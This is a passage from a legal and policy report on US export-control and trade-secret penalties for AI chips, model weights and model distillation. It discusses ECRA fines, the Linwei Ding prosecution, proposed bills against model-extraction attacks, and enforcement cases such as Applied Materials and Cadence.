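| ECRA | The defendant wilfully sent abroad an item that needed a licence for that destination, user or use | Weights no longer have their own control list entry |

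The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act works better against outside hackers than against employees. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who is allowed to open a file does not break this law by opening it for a bad reason.

An advantage of export law is that prosecutors need not prove the item was secret. But now that BIS has deleted ECCN 4E091, an engineer who sends stolen weights to a private Chinese start-up may have broken no export rule unless, for example, the start-up is on the Entity List or the engineer knows of a military-intelligence use. The exclusion for published information depends on whether the public can get the material, so if a thief posts stolen weights online, later copies might fall outside the EAR.

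The main prosecution of an AI company insider is that of Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. A later indictment put the number at more than 1,000. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. They would help a company build the machines to train a model, though they did not include any model's weights. While still at Google, Ding founded a Chinese company, Zhisuan, which planned to replicate Google's computing platform.

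In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all the espionage counts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Ding's application to a talent programme sponsored by that government was not enough. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

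The dismissal lowered the maximum sentence. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine, while each theft count carries up to 10 years and $250,000. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and about $189,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts the fine at $2,500, but Business Today puts it at $25,000. Ding is appealing his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts.

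A year in prison does little to deter theft when a stolen design could save a company millions of dollars. But this is only one case, and the judge evidently thought Ding was a poor spy. A better-organised thief would risk a longer sentence but might leave the country before anyone noticed the theft.

On 19 October the State Department then sanctioned five Chinese firms, including Zhisuan and MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the move "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures". For one MiraclePlus fund, Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026) lists a freeze on its property, a ban on all transactions except importing goods, and limits on loans from US banks.

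These sanctions rest on the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. The Act covers foreign persons who knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft of US trade secrets, if the theft has materially contributed to, or is reasonably likely to cause, a significant threat to national security or the economy, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress and the President Act to Protect America's Intellectual Property* (2023). It also covers those who gave significant support for such theft. The government first used the Act in February 2026, against a Russian broker of stolen trade secrets, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

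Under the Act, officials do not have to convince a jury or prove a benefit to a foreign government, so they could sanction Zhisuan even though the espionage counts against its founder had failed. The Act therefore usefully complements prosecution, which requires a defendant within reach of a US court.

Penalties for stealing a model should fall on the person who copies the files and the company that receives them, not on the developer. Fining developers for losing their weights might push them to pay for good security, which is expensive, but it would also give them a reason to hide a breach. Requiring security in advance, with outside assessors as under 4E091, would give them less reason to hide breaches.

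### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation can give a new model some of an existing model's skills without access to its weights. A company sends the existing model many questions that exercise the skills it wants, such as programming, then trains its own model to produce similar answers. Answers that include step-by-step reasoning are especially useful, because the new model learns the method as well as the result. This can cost much less than the original developer spent.

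Distillation is an ordinary technique when a developer uses its own models or has the owner's permission. The dispute concerns companies that distil a model in breach of its terms of use, often through accounts that hide who and where they are.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of the Chinese company DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026 Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its Gemini models. Anthropic reported the largest figures that month, with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed the exchanges to three Chinese companies, with more than 13 million from MiniMax, 3.4 million from Moonshot and about 150,000 from DeepSeek. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which could easily look like one busy programmer's use.

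The US government has since repeated the accusation. In an April memo described in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the White House said that entities mainly based in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against US models. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in July a top White House official accused Moonshot of using Fable to build Kimi K3. Zhou writes that Anthropic reported further large campaigns in October and stopped users from editing the conversation history, a way to draw out the model's reasoning.

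The developers can see their own traffic, so their claim that somebody is doing this at scale is credible. How much it helped the Chinese companies is far less certain. Just Security, which favours strong action, says the public debate has relied on disclosures by the targeted companies and that the record does not show how central distillation is to any particular developer. The accusation about Kimi K3 needs particular care because the June shutdown had left Moonshot less than a month to use Fable 5 by the time the accusation was made. That is enough time to collect answers and fine-tune a model, but probably not to train a large one from scratch.

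### Why a query is a poor fit for a licence

Even if access to a model could count as a release of technology, as Commerce seemed to believe in June, distillation would be hard to license. Each answer from the model is ordinary text, such as the solution to a programming exercise, and the harm comes from collecting millions of them. A licence requirement normally applies to a particular transaction. To catch distillation, BIS would have to add up queries across thousands of accounts, much as the November 2026 rule adds up chips across linked data centres, but here the customers lie about their identity.

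The developer would also be the exporter. If Anthropic answers a question from a false account, Anthropic has sent something abroad without a licence, and the company that deceived it is only the recipient. A penalty on developers might make them check customers more carefully, but they already have a strong commercial reason to do that.

Theft laws also fit poorly. An answer that a developer sends to a customer is not secret, and federal trade secret law allows people to discover a secret by reverse engineering a product. But it does not allow them to obtain one by misrepresentation, so the owner has a stronger case if they used false accounts. It is hard to predict how a court would weigh these points, which partly explains why legislators have proposed a new category of wrongdoing.

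### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

The main proposal in the U.S. Congress, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, does not treat distillation as an export. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced it on 15 April as H.R. 8283. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of an American closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The querying must also get around access controls, use fraudulent or unauthorised credentials, or break terms that forbid training on the model's answers. Officials may infer the purpose of the queries from their volume and timing, coordination between accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule.

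The bill also covers "fraudulent account network providers", foreign companies that knowingly supply accounts to help customers get around a developer's location restrictions. It excludes services that only hide a user's location so that people in a censored country can speak freely.

| Who | On what finding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign attackers | A government assessment that they conducted or directed an attack in the past year | A place on a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" for up to five years |
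| Foreign attackers, account sellers and majority-owned affiliates | A finding about attacks, or help with them, after the first assessment | A committee vote on adding them to the Entity List |
| Foreign attackers and account sellers | A government assessment | The President may freeze their US property and ban dealings with them |
| Anyone who breaches those sanctions | A breach of the sanctions | The penalties of the emergency powers statute |

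The agencies could make these findings without a court. They would have 180 days for the first assessment and could use evidence that they do not publish. The bill is aimed mainly at China and Russia, but its definition of an "entity of concern" includes any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack. A French start-up that trained on a chatbot's answers in breach of the chatbot's terms of use could therefore qualify, but an American start-up could not. Because developers write those terms, they would in effect help to decide who can face sanctions.

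The compulsory Entity List vote covers only attacks after the first assessment, which gives Chinese developers a chance to stop. The campaigns of 2025 and early 2026 would not trigger a vote, although BIS could still list the companies behind them under its existing powers. The sanctions are optional, and Just Security argues that this discretion gives the President bargaining power.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). In June, Huizenga offered the text as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). His version moved the assessment and the public list from the State Department to Commerce, which already runs the Entity List. In mid-November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass the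 Act (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). A milder bipartisan bill from October would have the government write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

Zhou reports that by October the US government had put no Chinese AI company on the Entity List over distillation. Listing one would mainly add a licence requirement for ordinary US goods and software, because companies headquartered in China already need a licence for advanced chips. It would not stop anyone from downloading the company's published weights. Just Security warns that American cloud providers would have to screen for listed companies and their affiliates, and that freezing a company's property would raise hard questions for US firms whose products use its open models. Other Chinese developers can also learn from those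 models, so abilities may spread beyond any listed company.

The account seller is probably the best target for a penalty. It knows it is evading a location restriction, whereas the developer is deceived and the company training the model is usually beyond the reach of US courts. Some sellers operate outside China, where friendly governments could act against them, and they depend on payment services that sanctions can cut off. New sellers will replace some of those that close, but the buyer loses accounts and time with each closure. The bill leaves these sellers off its public list unless they conducted or directed an attack themselves, even though developers could immediately use their names to look for linked accounts.

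## What are the penalties today, and how have they been applied?

Section 1760 of ECRA sets the penalties for exporting without a required licence, and they are the same for a chip, a machine tool or a file of model weights. A wilful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. For any violation, wilful or not, BIS can also impose a civil fine of up to $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Because the cap depends on the transaction's value, it is high for a shipment of servers and can be very low for a model.

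### Ten unlawful acts

The U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties* contains the text of section 1760 and lists ten unlawful acts:

| Clause | What it forbids | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Doing what the rules prohibit, or not doing what they require | A dealer ships H100s to Beijing without a licence |
| B | Causing, aiding, inducing, permitting or approving someone else's violation | A courier delivers the H100s |
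| C | Soliciting or attempting a violation | The shipment gets only as far as the airport |
| D | Conspiring or acting in concert to bring about a violation | Two dealers agree to split an order so that it attracts less attention |
| E | Buying, selling, storing, moving, financing or servicing an item while knowing of a violation connected with it | A technician repairs servers that she knows someone smuggled |
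| F | Making false statements to officials or hiding material facts | A dealer declares AI servers as ordinary computer parts |
| G | Acting with intent to evade the rules | A buyer sets up a shell company to order chips |
| H | Failing to report or keep records | A seller does not file a report that BIS requires |
| I | Altering a licence or other export document | A dealer changes the number of chips on a licence |
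| J | Breaching a denial order, which bans someone from exporting | A banned dealer ships anything subject to the EAR |

The clauses overlap, so one shipment with a forged invoice could breach A, F and G.

Under a further paragraph, any statement made to the Commerce Department about a licence continues in effect. The person who made it must report a material change as soon as they have information that would alert a reasonably careful person to it. This could matter for H200-class chips, because applicants must list the intended remote users from China and several other places. An applicant who submitted an accurate list in March could break the law by failing to report a new user in June.

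### One sale, four states of mind

Suppose a dealer in Texas sells $10 million of AI servers to a company in Singapore without a licence. The sale needed one because the buyer's ultimate parent is in Beijing. The penalties depend on what the dealer's sales manager knew.

Suppose a buyer deceives a dealer with forged papers naming a Singaporean owner, and the dealer's manager checks them in good faith. The dealer has still violated the EAR, and BIS can fine it. Lawyers call this strict liability, because the government does not have to prove intent or even carelessness.

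The manager notices that the orders come from a Beijing company's email address and decides not to ask about it. Deliberately avoiding the facts can count as "knowledge", as it can under the data centre rule. The dealer may now have breached clause E as well as clause A, and can expect a higher fine.

*Mistaken about the law.* The manager knows about the parent company in Beijing but believes that only the delivery address matters. He knows the facts, so the civil case is strong. A criminal case would probably fail, because "wilfully" generally means that a person knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which rule it broke.

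If the manager knows that the sale needs a licence and changes the paperwork to hide the parent company, the violation is wilful. He has committed a crime, and prosecutors can charge the dealer too.

Strict liability for export violations is older than ECRA. *Iran Air v. Kugelman* concerned US signal generators that went from Germany to Iran. An administrative judge dismissed the charge because officials had not proved that the airline knew it was breaking the law. A senior Commerce official overruled him on that point, and in 1993 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., agreed with the official that the earlier export statute did not require such proof.

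However, a seller violates section 744.24, the data centre rule, only if the seller knew of the prohibited use or avoided finding out about it. BIS therefore has to prove more against a chip seller in a remote access case than in one over an ordinary sale to a Chinese-owned buyer.

### Couriers, hosts and other helpers

Strict liability is harder to justify for a company that only provides a service to the exporter. The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022). BIS had accused FedEx of breaking the rule against causing, aiding or abetting a violation 53 times, because it carried aircraft parts and equipment to two organisations on the Entity List. According to BIS, FedEx's screening software flagged a recipient only if its name exactly matched the full name on the list, even when the address was nearly identical. FedEx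 settled for $500,000, or less than $10,000 per alleged violation. It then sued to challenge BIS's authority to hold a courier strictly liable for aiding a violation.

FedEx lost, but it faced a very demanding test. Because ECRA bars the usual kind of lawsuit against an agency, the company had to show that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers, a claim the court compared to a "Hail Mary pass". The court also noted that the regulation covered only people who "knowingly" helped until the Commerce Department removed the word in the 1980s.

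Two years later, in *Amazon Services LLC v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2024), the same court, the D.C. Circuit, cancelled a $1 million fine imposed on Amazon under a different statute for storing and delivering other sellers' illegally imported food and plants. The judges relied on a 2023 Supreme Court decision that aiding and abetting normally requires conscious and culpable participation. They gave three reasons for treating the FedEx case differently: the court had reviewed it more leniently, had decided it before the Supreme Court ruling, and was dealing with a law closely tied to national security.

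Strict liability for helpers therefore still applies under ECRA, though its legal basis is weaker than before. It could apply to a cloud company that unknowingly stores a file of controlled weights for a customer and transmits it abroad. That seems harsh when the company cannot see what the file contains. The size of the FedEx settlement suggests that BIS may penalise helpers less heavily than exporters, although the statute does not require it to.

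### How high a fine can go

ECRA itself caps criminal fines at $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for a large chip company. A general federal sentencing law lets a judge impose a higher fine, up to twice the offender's gain or the victim's loss, so the cap matters mostly for individuals and small firms.

Congress set the fixed civil sum at $300,000 in 2018, and annual inflation adjustments raised it to the $374,474 given in the eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*. That figure dates from January 2025 and still applies because the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 adjustment. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026) explains that the calculation needed October 2025 consumer price figures, which the government never published because it was shut down. The fixed sum matters only for transactions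 worth less than about $187,000, because above that, twice the transaction's value is larger.

The other half of the cap depends on what counts as the transaction. Nordic Maritime, a marine survey company, took controlled US equipment to Iran for a seismic survey and later made false statements to investigators. It argued that any fine should be based on the value of the equipment. The final decision, in the Federal Register's *In the Matters of: Nordic Maritime* (2020), instead took the value of the whole survey contract, about $15.7 million, and doubled it to $31,425,760. BIS brought the case under an older emergency powers statute, but the official who decided it noted that ECRA has the same rule.

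This reasoning could greatly increase the maximum penalty for unauthorised exports of AI weights. A developer might send controlled weights to a foreign bank as a small part of a $50 million contract to rebuild the bank's software. If the whole contract counts as the transaction, as it did in the Nordic case, the cap is $100 million, even if the parties valued the weights at much less.

### How BIS chooses the amount

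Most cases end in a settlement below the maximum penalty. BIS's settlement guidelines, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766*, base the starting point for the penalty on whether the case is "egregious" and whether the company reported itself. Whether a case is egregious is judged mainly by wilfulness, awareness and harm to the purpose of the controls.

| | Ordinary case | Egregious case |
|---|---|---|
| Company reported itself | Up to half the transaction value | Up to half the legal maximum |
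| BIS found out another way | Up to the transaction value | Up to the legal maximum |

Officials then adjust the figure, but never above the legal maximum. They can lower it if the company had a good compliance programme, promptly fixed a poor one or cooperated exceptionally well, or if BIS would have granted a licence had the company applied. Management involvement, concealment and a long pattern of violations can raise it. For minor breaches, BIS may send only a warning letter. For more serious breaches that did no great harm, it can require training and audits instead of a payment.

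Self-disclosure earns the discount only if BIS receives it before any US agency has learned much the same information from another source and started an inquiry. Under BIS's *Part 764*, senior management must have authorised the disclosure, and for a significant violation the company then has 180 days to submit a full account. A company that finds a significant violation and deliberately does not disclose it makes its position worse. These rules encourage disclosure but do not guarantee leniency, since BIS can still refer the matter to prosecutors.

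### Servers, a subscription and free weights

Three examples show how these rules apply to AI. Each assumes one violation and a valid licence requirement. The subscription example therefore also assumes that giving a foreigner access to a model is an export, which is the Commerce Department's disputed position of June 2026.

| Export | Ordinary, self-reported | Ordinary, not reported | Egregious, self-reported | Egregious, not reported (legal maximum) |
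|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers sold for $10 million | $5 million | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| Model subscription at $200 a month for a year ($2,400) | $1,200 | $2,400 | $187,237 | $374,474 |
| Weights given away, valued at zero | $0 | $0 | $187,237 | $374,474 |
| The same weights, valued at $50 million | $25 million | $50 million | $50 million | $100 million |

The figures are the highest starting points, before officials adjust them.

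The system works reasonably well for servers, because a dealer who hopes to make a 10% profit on a sale risks losing many times that amount. For the subscription, the legal maximum is 156 times the price, but the fine in an ordinary case starts at no more than $2,400. The fixed sum would have little influence on the fine unless BIS called the case egregious.

The last two rows concern the same gift of model weights. Because the weights are given away, their transaction value appears to be zero, so the fixed sum would apply even if the model cost a billion dollars to train. But if officials cannot otherwise ascertain the transaction value, the guidelines let them consider the items' market value or the exporter's economic benefit, though they do not list the cost of making the item.

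A developer would reply that the value can be ascertained, because the price was zero. BIS could answer that a price of zero doesn't measure what the recipient got, and that ECRA refers to the transaction's "value" rather than its price. BIS has the better argument if the developer licenses similar weights to other companies for money. If nobody has ever sold comparable weights, any market value would be little more than a guess, and a court might well prefer the fixed sum. For weights worth $50 million, the maximum based on market value is 267 times the fixed sum.

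The same difficulty arises when an employee sends stolen weights to a friend abroad and takes no payment. The criminal penalty matters more in that case, because a prison sentence does not depend on the value of the transaction.

### Counting violations when a model has many users

ECRA allows a separate fine for each violation, but it doesn't define what counts as one violation when thousands of people use a service at once. Suppose a developer ignores a letter like the one Anthropic received and keeps serving 10,000 foreign subscribers for a month, during which each pays $200 and has 20 conversations.

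| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum civil fine |
|---|---|---|
| The whole service, as one transaction worth $2 million | 1 | $4 million |
| Each subscriber | 10,000 | $3.7 billion |
| Each conversation | 200,000 | $75 billion |

Past cases suggest counting violations by subscriber. BIS charged the equipment maker Applied Materials with one violation per machine, even though each machine was shipped in several boxes. A subscriber is the nearest equivalent to a machine, because each subscriber has a separate contract, payment and identity, while a conversation looks more like one of the boxes. But each monthly renewal of a subscription could also count as a new transaction.

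Under the guidelines, however, officials generally charge only the most serious violation per transaction if a case settles before BIS files formal charges with an administrative judge. They also consider whether a single inadvertent mistake caused many violations. In an ordinary case, the number of violations doesn't change the starting point for the penalty, because 10,000 fines of up to $200 come to the same $2 million as one fine on the whole service.

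BIS would be unlikely to treat a developer's defiance of a direct order as an ordinary case. If the developer refused to settle, BIS could bring every available charge. In the Nordic case, the agency argued that three charges over one contract tripled the maximum penalty to $94 million, though the final penalty was a third of that. The constitutional ban on excessive fines would probably stop BIS from collecting $3.7 billion over $2 million of subscriptions. Even so, few companies would want to test that limit, so a developer has a strong reason to comply with an order before contesting it.

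### Losing the right to export

For a company that depends on US technology, a denial order can be worse than a fine. The order bars the company from taking part in any transaction subject to the EAR, and other businesses may not take part in such transactions with it. A Malaysian data centre operator under a denial order could not lawfully buy Nvidia chips from Nvidia or from a dealer in another country.

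BIS can impose the ban in several ways:

- **As a civil penalty.** Nordic and its chairman received a 15-year ban along with their fine.
- **After a criminal conviction.** The ban can last up to ten years and cover items that need no licence. BIS can extend it to people and companies connected with the offender.
- **As an emergency measure.** BIS's *Penalties* describes temporary denial orders, which officials can issue without hearing the other side, to prevent an imminent or continuing violation. They last up to 180 days, and BIS can renew them, for up to a year if the violations form a repeated or continuous pattern.

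A temporary denial order could in principle stop all of an AI developer's exports while the developer contested a letter about a single model.

Anyone convicted under ECRA of breaching a licensing control also forfeits the exported items, any property used in the crime and the gross proceeds. The dealer in Texas would forfeit the full $10 million sale price even if he had kept only $500,000 after paying for the servers. The Defense Department and other agencies can also suspend a violator from government contracts, which is a serious threat to developers that sell models to the military.

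### Related charges and time limits

Prosecutors often add or substitute charges from the general criminal code. Smuggling goods out of the United States carries up to ten years in prison, while false statements to officials and ordinary conspiracy each carry up to five. A conviction for any of these can also lead to a ten-year export ban. The smuggling law covers "merchandise, article, or object", which describes servers much better than model weights. In a case about a model, prosecutors would therefore depend more on ECRA and on proving that the model needed a licence.

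Section 1760 sets no time limit, so the general federal limit of five years applies to both civil fines and prosecutions. Congress extended the limit for sanctions violations to ten years in 2024 but did not change it for ECRA. Because five years is fairly short for investigations that span several countries, BIS asks companies to agree to pause the time limit. Under its guidelines, BIS may give credit to companies that agree, but it does not treat a refusal as an aggravating factor.

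### Applied Materials and the detour through Korea

In the largest recent civil case, the California company Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over chipmaking equipment for SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. BIS (2026) called it the second-highest penalty it had ever imposed and the maximum the law allowed.

According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026), Applied Materials had been making ion implanters, which embed charged atoms in silicon, at a factory in Massachusetts and shipping them directly to China. In spring 2020 it began planning to move some assembly to its Korean subsidiary, in case the US government restricted customers such as SMIC. On 25 September BIS sent it an is-informed letter requiring a licence for certain sales to SMIC. The next day a manager told staff they needed to go into "hyper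 drive" on Korea. BIS put SMIC on the Entity List that December.

Between March 2021 and June 2022, 54 machines went to SMIC through Korea without a licence. BIS brought charges over those shipments and two attempted ones. It valued the equipment at $126,250,150, which doubles to $252.5 million.

Applied Materials (2026) attributed the shipments to its "misunderstanding" of the regulations. Under customs law, goods can count as products of the country where a manufacturer substantially transforms them, and the company evidently hoped that final assembly in Korea would have a similar effect. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) describes the settlement as a rejection of that reasoning under the EAR. The mistake is somewhat plausible, but the company was an experienced exporter that had applied for more than 1,100 licences and was seeking several for the same kind of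 equipment at the time. The maximum fine suggests that BIS gave the explanation little weight.

One of the 56 charges is particularly important for AI developers because only the is-informed letter made a licence necessary. In November 2020, before SMIC and its subsidiaries were on the Entity List, Applied Materials tried to send one of them a $3.9 million machine. About $7.8 million of the total penalty therefore corresponds to a breach of the same kind of instrument that Anthropic received in June 2026, although the Applied Materials letter covered a familiar sort of goods and a named Chinese customer.

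The charge was also more than five years old by the time of the settlement, so the company had presumably agreed to suspend the limitation period.

### Cadence and Exyte

Cadence, which makes software for designing chips, faced criminal as well as civil charges. The Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* describes at least 59 exports to China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university on the Entity List. The United States believes that the university's supercomputers support nuclear weapons simulations.

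Cadence and its Chinese subsidiary sold to the university using another name for it. Three months after the listing, the subsidiary's head of sales told colleagues to write the university's real name only in Chinese characters because the subject was "too sensitive". The Chinese staff hid the customer's identity from Cadence's compliance team, but that did not protect Cadence, because a company is generally responsible for what its employees do in their jobs.

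In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and pay nearly $118 million in criminal penalties. According to BIS (2025), $45 million of this was forfeiture, which leaves a fine of about $73 million. Prosecutors said the fine was 20% below the maximum, which implies a maximum of about $91 million. That is roughly twice the forfeited sum and far above ECRA's $1 million maximum. BIS imposed a further $95 million, but the two agencies credited part of each payment against the other, so the total was just over $140 million.

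Cadence did not report itself, and it received only partial credit for cooperating because it failed to volunteer some communications and interviews with staff in China. Exyte, an engineering company that builds chip factories, did report itself. According to Mondaq, Exyte's penalty was $1.5 million in a case over Entity List restrictions on Chinese customers, and the maximum was more than $5 million. The two cases differ in too many ways to show how much disclosure alone reduces a penalty, but Exyte's result is consistent with the discount in the guidelines.

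Older settlements suggest that BIS usually aims for a penalty at or above the value of the goods. The Nordic decision compared several of them, mostly about oilfield or computer equipment for Iran or Syria:

| Company or person | Year | Value of transaction | BIS penalty | Penalty as multiple of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weatherford | 2013 | $50.1 million | $50 million | 1.0 |
| Aiman Ammar | 2015 | $3.6 million | $7 million, all but $250,000 suspended | 1.9 |
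| National Oilwell Varco | 2016 | just under $2.4 million | $2.5 million | about 1.0 |
| Yantai Jereh | 2018 | $381,881 | $600,000 | 1.6 |
| Nordic Maritime | 2020 | $15.7 million | $31.4 million | 2.0 |
| Applied Materials | 2026 | $126.3 million | $252.5 million | 2.0 |

These are selected serious cases, so they probably overstate the typical fine. Still, a large server company has good reason to take the formula seriously. Applied Materials could afford its penalty, about 1% of its 2022 revenue, but a small reseller fined twice the value of its sales would probably go bankrupt.

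### Prosecutions of chip smugglers

Prosecutors have generally pursued smaller businesses for smuggling AI chips. Their main success in 2025 was against the Houston company Hao Global and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu. Both pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to prosecutors, Hsu and others used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, which is the maximum for smuggling and half the 20 years ECRA allows.

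When the authorities made the case public in December 2025, they also announced charges against two other men. They accused one of conspiring to violate ECRA, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and the other of conspiring to smuggle goods, which carries up to ten.

In August that year, prosecutors in Los Angeles also charged two people behind ALX Solutions, a California company, with violating ECRA by shipping advanced Nvidia chips to China through other countries. In November, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with conspiracy, ECRA violations, smuggling and money laundering. The Florida prosecutors alleged in the indictment that about 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips had reached China and that investigators had stopped two further deliveries of more powerful chips.

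These cases suit criminal law because false labels and shell companies are good evidence that someone knew the trade was illegal. They are a weaker guide to how the law would penalise a data centre that rents chips to Chinese customers under its own name. The dispute would then be about what the operator knew and how the law applies, as it was with Applied Materials, and a civil penalty is more likely.

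### No penalty yet for exporting a model

BIS has not yet penalised anyone for exporting an AI model, and no court has convicted anyone of it. There has been little opportunity, because BIS never enforced ECCN 4E091 and Anthropic obeyed the June letter. The case against former Google engineer Linwei Ding concerned trade secrets and espionage, not export licences.

The nearest precedent is probably the Cadence case. Staff at the Chinese university downloaded some of Cadence's software from the company's website, and prosecutors treated those downloads as exports. They would presumably treat a listed Chinese laboratory's download of closed weights the same way. The precedent would be harder to apply to a chatbot, because users receive only answers, not a copy of the software.

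## How would new laws write the penalties?

Members of Congress have proposed toughening the penalties for unauthorised AI exports both by raising the fines in ECRA and by writing new prohibitions with their own penalties. But their main export bills don't specify how to count violations when a model has thousands of users, or how to value weights that nobody sold.

### The parts of a penalty clause

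A penalty clause has to specify the covered item, the forbidden act, who is liable, what they must have known and what counts as one violation. It also has to set a maximum penalty, list any defences and identify who may update the definitions.

Proposed bills differ widely. The *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in January 2025, would ban AI exports to China outright. The Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), from Jim Banks and five colleagues from both parties, would write chip limits into statute and require BIS to report licences to Congress. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a testing bill from Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, would fine developers at least $1 million a day for violations.

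| Part | One choice | Another choice |
|---|---|---|
| Covered item | Closed weights trained with 10^26 or more operations (ECCN 4E091, now deleted) | Anything that could contribute to AI capabilities (Hawley's export ban) |
| Forbidden act | Exporting without a required licence (ECRA) | Exporting to China at all (Hawley's export ban) |
| Persons liable | The exporter and anyone who helps (ECRA) | Foreign companies that extract a model's abilities (Deterring American AI Model Theft Act) |
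| Mental element | None for a civil fine, wilfulness for a crime (ECRA) | Knowledge of the prohibited use (section 744.24, the data centre rule) |
| Unit of violation | "Each violation", without a definition (ECRA) | Each day (Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act) |
| Size of penalty | A fixed sum or a multiple of the transaction's value (ECRA) | A share of worldwide turnover (EU AI Act) |
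| Defences | The information was already public (EAR) | The service only hides users' location so that they can speak freely (Deterring American AI Model Theft Act) |
| Who may update | BIS, by amending its regulations (ECRA) | BIS, but only after a waiting period, a committee vote and consultation with Congress (AI OVERWATCH Act) |

Strict liability is tolerable for servers, because a seller can work out their classification from a datasheet and knows where they are being shipped. It is harsh for a developer whose customers lie about where they are. A clause could make the developer liable only if it knew a customer's true location or failed to make reasonable checks.

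Weights and access also need different units for counting violations. A copy of the weights is permanent, so it makes sense to count each recipient as one violation. Access lasts only until the developer closes the account, so it is better to count each day of service. ECRA leaves the choice to BIS and the courts, so the maximum fine for serving 10,000 foreign subscribers for a month could be anywhere from $4 million to $75 billion.

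A narrow clause for closed weights might cover only models on a public list, which BIS could change by publishing a notice. It would forbid anyone to send a listed model's unpublished weights to a recipient in a D:5 country without a licence, if the sender knew or should have known who the recipient was. Each recipient would count as a separate violation. The maximum fine would be a multiple of the weights' market value or, if they have none, a share of what the model cost to train. A sender who had made the checks that BIS prescribes would have a defence.

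### The ECRA Penalty Increase Act

The ECRA Penalty Increase Act would raise only the maximum civil fine. Representatives Keith Self and Michael McCaul introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in October 2025 as *H.R. 5853* (2025). The maximum in the statute would rise from $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, to $1.2 million or four times the value, whichever is greater. The increase would apply only to violations on or after the day the Act becomes law.

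The companion bill from Senators John Kennedy and Andy Kim has the same figures and start date (U.S. Senate, *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*). House members also proposed the change as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 5853 by 44 votes to 0 on 22 April 2026 (wtfvote.us, *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*). The Senate version, S. 4883, went to the Banking Committee on 24 June (wtfvote.us, *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*).

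| Export | Maximum civil fine today | Under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Servers sold for $10 million | $20 million | $40 million |
| Model subscription worth $2,400 | $374,474 | $1.2 million |
| Weights given away, valued at zero | $374,474 | $1.2 million |
| The same weights, valued at $50 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| Applied Materials' machines ($126.3 million) | $252.5 million | $505 million |

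The new fixed sum would be four times the original $300,000 but 3.2 times the current figure, which has been adjusted for inflation. It would set the maximum civil fine for transactions worth less than $300,000, whereas the current sum does so for those worth less than about $187,000. The criminal penalties would stay the same, so the civil fine for exporting a cheap item could exceed ECRA's $1 million criminal fine.

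The Act would change less than these figures suggest unless BIS also rewrote its settlement guidelines. In an ordinary case, the guidelines base the starting fine on the transaction's value, so the fine for the $10 million server sale would still start at no more than $10 million. The starting point would double only in egregious cases.

The old maximum would also remain in use for years. BIS has five years to bring a case, so if the Act became law in 2027, a sale made in November 2026 that investigators uncovered in 2030 would still carry a maximum penalty of $20 million.

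### Would higher fines deter?

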